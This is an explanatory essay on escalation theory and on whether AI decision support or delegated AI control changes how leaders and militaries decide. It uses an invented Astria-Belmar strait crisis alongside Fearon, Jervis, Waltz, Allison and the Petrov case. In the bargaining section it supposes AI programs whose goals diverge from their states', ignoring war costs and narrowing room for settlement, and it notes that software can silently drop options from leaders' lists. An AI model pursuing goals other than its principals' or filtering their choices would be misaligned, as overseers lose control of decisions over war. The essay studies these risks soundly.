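# Human judgment in escalation, and whether AI changes how leaders and militaries decide

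## Escalation and the claim that AI changes it

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant. A border skirmish that grows into an invasion is escalation, and so is an exchange of threats that ends with one side moving missiles. International relations scholars have mostly explained escalation by what leaders believe, fear and want, and by what they try to signal to the other side. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence and suggest courses of action, and some of these scholars ask whether explanations based on human choice will still hold.

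The definition is close to one in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. The definition's last few words matter most, because more violence is not always escalation. Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College, gave the British magazine Prospect an example from the war in Ukraine. In his view, flying more air sorties would not really count as escalation, but a Russian strike on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would take the war to a new level.

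Strategists call the line between the two a threshold. Some thresholds are obvious to everyone, such as an international border or the first use of a nuclear weapon. Others exist for only one side. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to attack an air-defence target because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not yet faced cruise missiles in that war, saw the strike as a major escalation. A threshold may also not exist until somebody crosses it. RAND notes that American leaders may not know how they would respond to an attack on their satellites until one happens.

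### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it hopes to end up better off, but its leaders can badly misjudge what follows. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple the British war economy. It expected a decisive advantage and no serious response, but Britain fought on and the United States entered the war much sooner than Germany had anticipated.

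Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not expect the other to see it as crossing a line. In late 1950, after expelling the North Korean army from the south, United Nations forces pushed on into North Korea. Officials considered whether China would intervene and dismissed the possibility. China sent in its army, and the war lasted more than two further years. China had tried to warn the United States, but too subtly, and did not realize that the warning had been missed. More recent work in Chinese records suggests that the line was the 38th parallel. Historians had long assumed that China intervened because of the UN advance, weeks later, towards the Yalu River, far to the north on the Chinese border.

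Accidental escalation results from an act that the leaders in charge did not intend, such as a malfunction or an unauthorized attack. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

Only the opening error in that sequence was an accident; people chose the rest. Conflicts often grow through such a mix of forms, which makes prevention harder because each form needs a different remedy. A threat may deter a leader who is weighing whether to escalate, but it does nothing to restrain a leader who cannot see that there is a line to cross. That leader needs information. Training, reliable equipment and clear rules about when to fire help prevent accidents. RAND adds that the remedies can interfere with one another,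 because a gesture meant to prevent misunderstanding may suggest a reluctance to fight and encourage the other side to push harder.

### Kahn's ladder

The best-known image of escalation is a ladder, which Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist, set out in *On Escalation* in 1965. Its 44 rungs fall into seven groups separated by six thresholds. A review in the Harvard Crimson (1965) described the climb from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. Rung four is a "confrontation of wills", rung twelve is large conventional war, and rung fifteen is "barely nuclear war", which the two sides might agree to treat as an accident. More than half the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn nonetheless thought the line between using and not using them was the most important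 one to preserve, because no other limit in war was as clear or as easy to understand.

Kahn's ladder describes how a crisis could escalate, not how it will. In a passage reprinted in a Hudson Institute collection of his writing, Kahn describes many paths from a small crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". The publisher's summary of his *On Escalation* (2010 edition) explains that the opponents have decisions to make at each rung before they escalate further.

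The ladder describes deliberate escalation well enough, but it is a poor guide to cases such as Korea in 1950 or London in 1940. Nobody falls up a ladder, as RAND points out, whereas states do escalate without meaning to. RAND prefers the image of a party crossing a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. A ladder also ranks actions that have no agreed order. For example, there is no agreement on whether the first conventional bombing of a city is a higher rung than the first gas attack on a military target. The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that the ladder is "too neat", and dangerously misleading without Kahn's own explanations.

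### From a collision to an order

A decision pathway is the sequence of collecting information, assessing it, forming options, authorizing an act and interpreting the response. In an invented example, two states, Astria and Belmar, both claim a strait. At two in the morning, an Astrian frigate and a Belmari patrol ship collide there, and three Astrian sailors go missing.

Within minutes, the frigate's captain radios that the Belmari patrol ship rammed the frigate. The captain was asleep at the time and is repeating what the watch officer said. Naval headquarters pulls the radar track, asks for satellite images and searches for intercepted Belmari radio traffic. The track shows the patrol ship turning towards the frigate ninety seconds before the impact. One intercept, half of it noise, contains the word "steering".

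Analysts in the Astrian capital must now interpret this. An order to ram and a jammed rudder would explain the sudden turn equally well. One analyst mentions two near misses in the previous month. Another points out that the patrol ship suffered more damage, which is odd for an attacker. They settle on "probably deliberate, low confidence". Two more offices then edit the sentence for the president's morning briefing, and "low confidence" ends up in the second paragraph.

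The defence staff draws up four options. Astria can protest and propose a joint inquiry, send warships to escort its vessels, seize a Belmari ship, or strike the base from which the patrol ship sailed. Waiting a day for better images is not on the list, because a colonel thought it would look weak. The president faces an angry parliament and remembers a humiliating retreat two years earlier, but does not want a war over a rudder. The president sends two destroyers to the strait with orders not to fire unless fired upon, and telephones the Belmari leader to explain that they are there for protection.

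In Belmar the same chain now runs in the other direction. Officers can see two destroyers and have heard about a telephone call, which may be sincere or may be cover. Their leader puts the coastal missile batteries on alert and offers to help search for the missing sailors. Analysts in Astria must then work out whether the alert or the offer better reflects the leader's intentions.

The collision was deliberate escalation if Belmar's government ordered the ramming, and accidental if the patrol ship's rudder jammed. Whatever caused the collision, Astria escalated inadvertently if its destroyers, on their way to protect Astrian ships, passed an islet that Belmar treats as the limit of what it will tolerate. The radar track would look the same whether the patrol ship's captain or its rudder caused the collision, so somebody has to judge which it was.

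The same doubt arises in real incidents. MarineLink's *Philippines, China Scrum (again) in the South China Sea* (2026) describes an encounter at the disputed Second Thomas Shoal in July 2026. Philippine officials said that one of their navy personnel had suffered a blow to the head, while China's coast guard said that two Philippine rubber boats had rammed a Chinese patrol boat. Each government summoned the other's ambassador. Basic facts can take far longer to come out. BSS's *China confirms sailors died in 2025 South China Sea collision* (2026) reports that Beijing took about a year, until August 2026, to confirm that two of its sailors had died in a collision that involved only Chinese ships.

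Few provocative incidents end in war. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that such incidents can escalate a crisis, but that history offers few examples of wars that policymakers did not authorize. If so, what happens between the first report of an incident and the leader's order deserves most of the attention.

### Decision support, delegation and language models

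Software can play more than one role in that stretch. A decision-support system gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations and leaves the choice to them. In Astria, such a system might compare the radar track with thousands of earlier ones and put the chance of a deliberate ramming at 70 per cent. The analysts may accept or reject the figure.

Delegation means giving a machine or a subordinate the authority to act without a further decision from above. It is much older than computers. Astria's president delegated when he or she sent the destroyers out with permission to return fire, because a captain could then start a battle without consulting the capital. A government delegates to a machine when it lets a ship's defences fire on an incoming missile automatically, or lets a program respond to a cyberattack. Delegation is clearly distinct from decision support in principle,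 but less so in practice when an official under time pressure approves whatever the software recommends.

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions, follow instructions and complete tasks. Such a model could serve as decision support, by drafting the four options for the president, or it could hold delegated authority. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, two scholars of international relations, describe language models as simply predicting which symbol comes next, and conclude that the models do not deliberate, judge or understand. Other researchers dispute that conclusion. The question about escalation does not depend on who is right, because a machine that reasons in an unfamiliar way could surprise a rival as much as one that does not reason at all.

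### The claim

In 2008, RAND called it "almost axiomatic" that people, not weapons, escalate conflicts. Two works from 2026 are, in effect, about how long that claim will remain safe to make.

The more cautious of them is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026; this is Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, not the Herman Kahn of the ladder). They hold that theories of war and peace rest on an understanding of human agency, and they list what earlier research has found to shape decisions about force, including institutions, group psychology, cognitive biases, a leader's education and background, and emotions. AI, they write, "could meaningfully alter traditional decision-making pathways for leaders and militaries". The "could" is deliberate, as their own evidence comes from an experiment in which West Point cadets identified aircraft with machine advice, a task very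 different from a president's decisions. They add that if officers rely too heavily on such systems, or distrust them too much, models of future crises need to include lower levels of command than theorists usually examine. In the Astrian case, that would mean studying the analysts and the colonel as well as the president.

In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that when a government estimates how likely an adversary is to fight, it assumes that human deliberation, forbearance and fear guide the adversary's choices, and that the adversary communicates as people do, for example by signalling a wish to calm things down. Belmar's officers make this assumption when they ask what the Astrian president meant by the telephone call. The assumption doesn't match what happened if a machine chose the response, or if a leader adopted a machine's recommendation without much thought.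 Erskine and Miller think the mismatch is worst where a state has delegated its defence to automated systems that act faster than people can. They cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which underwater drones set off an unintended war, partly because one of them cannot recognize a warning shot. They expect such mismatches to cause unintended escalation, and they expect deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the likely harm to the attacker look too great, to become less dependable.

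Erskine and Miller make more confident predictions than Kahn and colleagues. They call more direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede later in the same article that the proposal "remains speculative". Kahn and colleagues focus on the risk that people within a government or an armed force may trust a machine too much or too little. Erskine and Miller also see a risk between governments, since Astria's use of AI could mislead Belmar even if it served Astria well.

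Put together, the claim rests on four premises:

1. Theories of war depend on human choice.
2. Human judgment affects whether conflicts escalate.
3. AI changes that judgment or replaces it.
4. The change alters the risk of war.

A premise about theories of escalation describes what scholars have written, and all of them could be mistaken. Whether human judgment affects escalation is a separate question, which has to be settled by studying crises. A reader concerned only about war can skip the premise about theories and consider whether judgment affects escalation, how AI affects that judgment, and what risk results. The premise is needed to decide whether the theories need rewriting, because that depends first on what they assume.

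The word "alters" could mean that the risk rises or falls. Most writers on the subject expect it to rise. But in one of the articles that Erskine and Miller introduce, the philosopher Karina Vold argues that decision-support systems could improve commanders' reasoning, partly by offsetting emotional and physical fatigue.

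## What theories of war assume about human choice

Every theory of war describes a choice, but the theories differ over who or what makes it and how much it matters that the chooser is human. Some would apply almost unchanged to a machine, while those that explain war by fear, wishful thinking or a particular leader's past would lose much of their content.

In the thinnest sense, an agent is anything that has goals and chooses means to reach them, such as a chess program. Human agents also have a psychology. They get tired and frightened, they want to think well of themselves, and a recent humiliation can weigh on them more than a distant gain. In a third sense, agents are responsible if they can understand a duty, weigh it against other reasons and act on the result, so other people can fairly blame them for failing to do so. Astria's president was an agent in all three senses when ordering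 two destroyers into the strait. A program that gave the same order would have goals, or something that works like goals, but perhaps no human psychology or responsibility.

Scholars of international relations have seldom separated these senses. They commonly treat a state as an idealized person who is independent, undivided and perfectly rational. This description fits neither people nor governments well, and few scholars who rely on it explain what makes a state an agent. A government can deliberate through its procedures, and other governments hold it to its treaties, but it feels no fear. Because scholars have left the agency of states so vague, they have little to go on when they ask what would make a machine an agent.

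### The bargaining range

Bargaining theory assumes only that leaders have goals and choose the means to pursue them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave the theory its standard form. War destroys lives and money, so both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to whatever terms the war will eventually produce. A leader's belief that a war is worth the losses therefore explains less than it seems to, because it leaves open the harder question of why two governments failed to find a settlement that both preferred to fighting.

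Suppose that Astria (A) and Belmar (B) must divide the strait, and that the whole of it is worth 1 to each. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and Astria wins with probability 0.6. Fighting costs Astria 0.10 and Belmar 0.15. These costs are relative to the prize, so a state that cares little about the strait has high costs even if it expects to lose few ships. Each side's expected value for war is its chance of winning times the prize, less its costs:

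- Astria: 0.6 × 1 − 0.10 = 0.50
- Belmar: 0.4 × 1 − 0.15 = 0.25

Astria prefers a settlement to war if it gets more than 0.50. Belmar does if it gets more than 0.25, which leaves Astria less than 0.75. Both therefore prefer a settlement when Astria's share is between 0.50 and 0.75, which is called the bargaining range. If p is Astria's chance of victory and cA and cB are Astria's and Belmar's costs of war, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 0.25.

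A shift in military strength moves the range but does not eliminate it. If Astria's chance of victory rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.70 to 0.95. Belmar would have to give up more, but both sides would still prefer a deal in that range to war. For this reason, the economists Baliga and Sjostrom write in a survey of the theory that the balance of power and contested territory cannot explain war by themselves.

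Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. Both governments know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They can divide the strait at any point. And neither likes to gamble, so each would prefer half the strait to a coin toss for all of it. Fearon thinks few leaders have liked such gambles, though Hitler may have been an exception.

### Why rational states might still fight

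One of Fearon's explanations combines private information with incentives to misrepresent it. Belmar knows better than Astria how much it is willing to suffer. Suppose Astria sees an 80 per cent chance that Belmar's costs are 0.15 and a 20 per cent chance that Belmar is tougher, with costs of only 0.05. A demand for 0.65 of the strait is safe, because even the tougher Belmar would do no better by fighting. A demand for 0.75 brings war if Belmar is tough, but it gives Astria an average of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70, which is more than 0.65. Astria therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 20 per cent chance of a war that both sides would rather have avoided.

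Belmar could announce that it is tough, but Astria would learn nothing, because a Belmar that expected war to hurt it badly would announce the same thing. Fearon proves that, as long as Astria does not pick its demand at random, announcements that carry no penalty change neither the demand nor the risk of war. To be believed, Belmar has to do something that a less resolved state would not dare do, such as mobilizing troops or making a public vow that would damage its leader if broken. These signals are informative because they are dangerous, so a rational state may raise the risk of war to prove that it would fight. The economist Thomas Schelling had analysed this use of risk decades earlier.

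Fearon finds the pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor hid how firmly Germany was backing Austria because he feared Germany would look like the aggressor. Perhaps as a result, Britain did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time backing down had become much harder.

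States can also disagree about who would win. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence and knew what its reformed army could do, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. Such disagreement can eliminate the bargaining range. If Astria puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and Belmar puts its own at 0.6, Astria will accept no less than 0.70 and Belmar will concede no more than 0.55, so no deal is acceptable to both, whether the estimates come from generals or software.

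Two states that agree on all the facts may still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and compares it to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose Astria would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if Belmar did. Given the costs of war, Astria would attack if it got less than 0.65 of what is in dispute, and Belmar would attack if Astria got more than 0.60, so no division would keep both at peace. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often so large, and expects it mostly to narrow the range of acceptable bargains and make other problems harder to solve.

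A shift in power creates a commitment problem that unfolds over time. Suppose the strait yields a benefit of 1 every year, each side values a year's benefit at nine-tenths of the previous year's, and Astria's chance of victory will rise from 0.6 to 0.8 next year and stay there. If Belmar fights now, it can expect 0.4 a year permanently, which is worth 4 today, or 3.85 after the cost of the war. If Belmar keeps the peace, the most that Astria can give it this year is the whole strait, worth 1. From next year a stronger Astria will leave Belmar only 0.185 a year, just enough to keep it from fighting, which is worth 1.665 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.665 to Belmar, so it attacks. Astria would gladly promise to stay moderate, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep the promise once it is stronger. German leaders feared Russia's growing power in 1914 for this sort of reason. Fearon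 thinks the fear made them more willing to run risks, but doubts that it produced the war by itself.

Some stakes also look impossible to divide. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. If Astria could have only all of the strait or none of it, no settlement would fall between 0.50 and 0.75. Fearon finds indivisibility a less compelling explanation for war, because governments can usually pay compensation or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Astria and Belmar could draw lots for the strait at odds of 0.6 to 0.4, which would match their chances in a war without the deaths and damage, but the loser might refuse the result and fight anyway.

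### A machine at the bargaining table

In Fearon's theory, states have preferences, form estimates and choose the option they expect to be best for them. A computer program could do this, perhaps more faithfully than a cabinet. For example, when an adversary is unexpectedly firm, rational leaders should sometimes conclude that it is stronger than they thought and that their own chance of victory is lower. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although they often revise their view of an opponent's resolve.

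The weak point would be any mismatch between the program's goals and the state's. Astria would accept as little as 0.50 because war would cost it 0.10. A program that was not instructed to count drowned sailors might set that cost at zero and reject anything below 0.60. If Belmar relied on a similar program, the range would shrink to a single point. Both programs would be bargaining rationally, but toward goals that differed from their states'. Human rulers' goals can also differ from their states'. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, though he considers such leaders very important in practice.

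AI also creates a problem for explanations of war that rely on private information, because they assume that somebody has that information. Belmar's president normally knows better than anyone in Astria whether Belmar will fight. If the answer depends partly on software that its own operators cannot predict in an unfamiliar crisis, Belmar cannot reveal its resolve even when it wants to. Bargaining theorists could treat this as uncertainty that both sides share, but they would have to stop assuming that each government knows whether it will fight.

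### Misperception, spirals and deterrence

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who brought psychology into the study of foreign policy, relied much more on how people think. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) uses "misperception" broadly, to include wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. It describes two models of conflict that assume opposite errors about an adversary's intentions. In the model behind deterrence theory, an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight, perhaps because it mistakes their offers of compromise for weakness. In the spiral model, two states that could have settled their differences each wrongly see the other as dangerous, and both answer threats with more threats.

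Firmness helps against an aggressor but feeds a spiral, so the right policy depends on what the adversary wants. Jervis regards the quarrel between supporters of the deterrence and spiral models as mainly a dispute about the intentions of particular states. Growing hostility does not prove that a spiral is under way. The United States and Japan took increasingly harsh measures against each other before Pearl Harbor, but Jervis thinks these largely revealed an existing conflict, since Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China. Correcting misperceptions does not always bring peace, either. Jervis believes that Hitler and his opponents would have fought even if they had understood each other, whereas the leaders of 1914 might well have held back had they known that the war would last four years.

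Jervis suspects that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, and traces this to ordinary habits of mind. Leaders want to think well of themselves, so they assume that others can see their peaceful motives. In 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed the risk of Chinese intervention in Korea, arguing that the Chinese understood the United States was no threat to them. When China intervened, American leaders concluded that it must be implacably hostile. People also notice threats more readily than friendly acts. The Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in the West.

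People also read messages with their own worries in mind. Shortly before the Spanish-American War, President William McKinley gave a speech with what he thought was a strong warning that the United States might intervene in Cuba. Spanish officials, who were mainly worried about American aid to Cuban rebels, studied the parts that seemed to bear on that aid and passed quickly over the warning.

Losses also distort judgment. Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Jervis notes that most people prefer a certain $10 to a 20 per cent chance of $55, but would rather take a 20 per cent chance of losing $55 than accept a certain loss of $10. A leader who has just lost ground in a crisis may therefore take risks they would have refused a week earlier. Both sides can feel they are losing at the same time if they measure from different starting points. This tendency undercuts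 Fearon's assumption that states dislike gambling, and it applies to ordinary leaders as well as unusual ones like Hitler.

If programs replaced the people, much of this explanation would no longer apply, because a program has no need to think well of itself. It would still make errors, possibly including some learned from people, but a list of human biases would not be enough to predict them. Part of the spiral model would still apply. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself, and describes one type in which a state knowingly takes steps for its own security that also make others less secure. Two programs, each designed only to protect its own side, could produce such a spiral without misperceiving anything.

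A mixture of people and machines is more likely. Erskine and Miller fear a mismatch between a machine's choices and a rival's reading of them, and human psychology would worsen it. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* points out that people are inclined to see intention where none exists. If a program had moved the Astrian destroyers, Belmar's officers might see a hostile motive in the result of a setting that an engineer chose months before.

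Threats could also fail if the target did not mind the punishment. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis observes that one person's punishment may occasionally be another's reward, as when Br'er Rabbit, in the folk tale, begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he is at home. States rarely want to be punished, and a leader can safely assume that a rival does not want its cities destroyed. If a program made the rival's decisions, the leader would need to know how it had been designed before assuming that their destruction would affect its decisions.

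### Waltz and the structuralist objection

Kenneth Waltz gave a reason to think that changing who or what decides matters little. *Man, the State, and War* (1959) sorted explanations of war into three "images", or levels: individual leaders or human nature, the internal character of states, and the international system, where no authority stands above the states. Fearon quotes the book's best-known statement about the international system, that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it".

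Waltz later developed this last image into structural realism, also called neorealism. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) notes that states with very different governments, economies and ideologies have all fought wars, as have tribes and street gangs. If the supposed causes vary and war keeps returning, some cause must lie in what stays the same. For Waltz that is anarchy, the absence of any central authority with a monopoly on legitimate force. Each state has to protect itself, but its weapons alarm its neighbours, who arm in response. This can happen even if every state wants only safety.

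Waltz's theory resembles the economics of markets. Economists can say a lot about how firms respond to competition without studying their managers, and Waltz likewise treats states as single actors that want at least to survive. The variable in his theory is the number of great powers. In 1914 there were several, and Germany felt compelled to follow Austria-Hungary into war because losing its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. During the Suez crisis of 1956, when there were only two, the United States could refuse to back Britain and France because its own security did not depend on them. Waltz concluded that two great powers are safer than several because he thought their tendency to overreact was less dangerous than the miscalculations that several powers make.

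A structuralist can therefore object that researchers who study AI and human judgment are looking for the causes of war in the wrong place. If Astria replaced its president with a program designed to ensure the country's survival, it would have the same neighbours as before and still nobody to call for help, just as a firm that lets software set its prices still has competitors. Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that even changes in weaponry leave realism's explanatory power intact. A structuralist would take seriously the possibility that AI might shift power from one state to another, but would care far less about who or what made the decisions.

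The best reply draws largely on Waltz, who wrote that neorealism explains why war keeps recurring, not why particular wars are fought. To explain a given war, one has to look at "the situations, the characters, and the interactions of states". In an article on arms control, Jervis similarly notes that the structural view does not specify when and where fighting will break out. Anarchy alone cannot explain why the First World War began in 1914, for example, because Europe was just as anarchic in 1913. Escalation happens in particular crises, and structural theory leaves open whether a government acts this week or waits, and whether it stops at a blockade or goes on to bomb.

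Waltz also credited the United States and the Soviet Union with being "wary, alert, cautious, flexible, and forbearing" when it mattered. He thought they had learned this from their situation, because two great powers have the most to gain from a calculated response. But his argument requires a decision-maker that can learn this lesson, and the fact that human leaders apparently did is only weak evidence that an AI program would.

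Even if structure leaves much about war unexplained, human judgment may not explain the rest. Some of what looks like a leader's wisdom or folly may be luck. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Inside the government

Waltz and Fearon both treat the state as a single actor. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) set out to show what this leaves out. He observed that most analysts explain a government's action by finding a goal that would make it a reasonable choice. He called this the rational policy model and added two others, one based on organizations and the other on bureaucratic politics.

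Allison illustrates the difference with a chess game seen on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer would assume at first that one player was trying to win. After several games, though, the viewer might suspect that semi-independent organizations were each moving their own pieces by routine, or that several players with different goals shared control of the pieces and bargained over each move. One of those players might let a knight be captured because the loss left his own rook in a more important position.

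In the rational account of the missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers considered six kinds of response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, including doing nothing, diplomacy and invasion. They settled on a naval blockade because it showed firmness and left the next decision to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The organizational model focuses on where such options come from. Allison compares a government to an American football team, whose quarterback can call only plays his players have already learned. Leaders also get information through organizations. Some advisers favoured a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites until the Air Force said it could not guarantee destroying every missile. An attack big enough to deal with Soviet and Cuban retaliation would have needed at least 500 sorties, and the option lost much of its appeal.

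Software would require fewer changes to this organizational model than to any theory that depends on a leader's psychology. Organizations already follow routines that let them act without fresh judgment, and a program can become another routine. In Astria, a colonel kept "wait a day" off the president's list. A program that drafted the options could omit that one in every crisis without anyone deciding that it should. Allison wrote that leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" large organizations. A leader who did not know what the program had omitted would have even less control.

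The bureaucratic model assumes that the participants in a decision are people, or at least players who have interests and can strike deals. A program has no career to protect, but the officials who run it do, and their agency gains influence when a forecast impresses the president. Colleagues can bargain with a general who wants an air strike. They would find it harder to bargain over a program's numerical forecast, and might argue about who controls the software instead.

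Allison's models are better at showing where to look inside a government than at predicting what it will do. Allison described his propositions about organizations as tendencies that hold "more or less". In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein contends that the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's work neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems.

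### Individual leaders

Research on individual leaders gives the most weight to who is in charge. Daniel Byman and Kenneth Pollack, in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (2001), argued that leaders' aims and abilities help determine what states want and how they pursue it. They compared, for example, Otto von Bismarck, who worked to keep Germany's rivals apart after 1871, with Kaiser Wilhelm II, whose policies helped bring them together even though Germany's location had not changed.

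*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, looks for patterns in the backgrounds of more than 2,400 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts, and former rebels were also more prone to use force. These patterns do not prove that the leaders' experience made them more likely to fight. A country in a dangerous region may be more likely both to choose a former soldier as leader and to end up in a war.

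If the patterns reflect experience, they depend on leaders drawing on that experience when they decide. A former rebel and a former lawyer who both accepted the same program's recommendation would act alike, and their biographies would explain less. Their pasts might still matter if one was more willing than the other to overrule the program.

### Who takes the blame

None of these theories requires a decision-maker whom others can hold responsible, but responsibility matters in bargaining theory when leaders signal their intentions. A leader can make a threat more believable by issuing it in public, because voters will then punish a retreat. Fearon acknowledges that this departs from treating the state as a single actor, since it assumes a leader who answers to an audience. Voters cannot remove a program from office, so if a program would decide whether to carry out the threat, issuing it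 in public makes it more believable only if voters would still blame the leader for the result.

Leaders may try to escape that blame. Erskine and Miller warn that people who mistake a system's output for a reasoned judgment may also imagine the system can bear responsibility, which would let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". A leader who expected to escape blame would have less to lose by backing down from a public threat or by following a recommendation to attack.

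Rival governments assign blame too. Research cited by Just Security suggests that national security experts may be less inclined to escalate over a human error, such as the accidental shooting down of an aircraft, than over an error by an AI-directed system. They apparently escalate over the AI error to punish the rival for handing a lethal decision to a machine. If governments react the same way, they could protest if a person shot down an aircraft by mistake but launch a retaliatory strike if an AI-directed system did.

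## Whether human judgment holds escalation back

Popular accounts credit two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov, with preventing nuclear war by using their own judgment. Their stories are the usual evidence that human judgment holds escalation back. Both men probably made a dangerous moment safer, but historians dispute how close the world came to war, and other people under similar pressure judged badly.

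### The false alarm of 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty south-west of Moscow, at the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system warned of one incoming American missile, then four more. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who would report to the general staff. Chatham House, a British research institute, has reconstructed what he did, mostly from interviews he gave years later.

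Petrov first checked the readings from other satellites, which matched the warning. His console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but this made him more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that rating in those conditions. Bad weather ruled out a visual check, and he had no radar data to confirm the launches. He also thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, launched from more than one base. He later recalled putting the odds of a real attack at "50/50". He correctly reported a false alarm, which later assessments attributed to sunlight reflecting onto a satellite's infrared sensors.

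Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night, and the colleague might have decided differently. Petrov had good reasons to distrust this particular system. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and twelve of the satellites had already failed.

It is much less certain that Petrov prevented a war. Some specialists think the warning may have gone to the general staff automatically. At least three higher command centres would have assessed it before anyone decided to act. Soviet forces probably would not have launched on a warning alone, because they planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The most drastic immediate response would have been a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to receive a launch order. Petrov could not be sure how his superiors would respond, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed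 the attack.

### How much an alarm proves

Petrov's doubt that a first strike would involve only five missiles came from outside the warning system. Such background beliefs matter because the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. In a calm period, an officer thinks the chance of an attack at any given check is 1 in 10,000. A million checks would then include 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, so an alarm means about a 9 per cent chance of attack.

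In a crisis, the officer might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. A million checks would then include 10,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 9,900 of them and give 990 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. An officer who recommends retaliation only when an attack is more likely than not would dismiss the alarm in the calm period and act on it in the crisis, although the sensor is equally accurate in both.

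The officer has to estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, because there is no figure to look up. If the true chance in the crisis were 1 in 1,000, the alarm would raise it only to about even. A frightened officer who overestimated that initial chance tenfold would conclude that an attack was nearly certain.

Details of the alarm can bring the estimated odds of an attack back down. Suppose one in 50 real first strikes would begin with only five missiles, while one in five malfunctions would produce that pattern. The pattern is then ten times likelier in a malfunction, so the officer in the crisis should lower the odds from ten to one in favour of an attack to even. A program could make the same calculation, but only if its designers had included the number of missiles. Chatham House doubts that programmers can foresee everything that might matter.

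Soviet officials had reason to be afraid in September 1983. The United States was building up its forces, and since 1981 Soviet intelligence had been running Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs of an American first strike. Its reports were often inflated, which made the leadership want more of them.

Twenty-five days before Petrov's alarm, Soviet radar operators were tracking an American reconnaissance plane when an off-course Korean airliner crossed its path, and they confused the two. A fighter pilot following the airliner reported that it had flashing lights, but the controllers on the ground apparently thought nothing of this. He obeyed an order to fire, killing all 269 people on board. The controllers had evidence that did not fit a spy flight, just as Petrov had evidence that did not fit an attack, but only Petrov let it change the conclusion.

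### The submarine B-59

Arkhipov's story is harder to establish. On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. The US Navy, which soon began blockading the island, hunted the submarines without knowing about the nuclear weapons. On 24 October, the Navy issued a notice that its ships would drop small, harmless explosive charges as a signal to surface, and the State Department passed it to Moscow. The submarine commanders later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. They had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.

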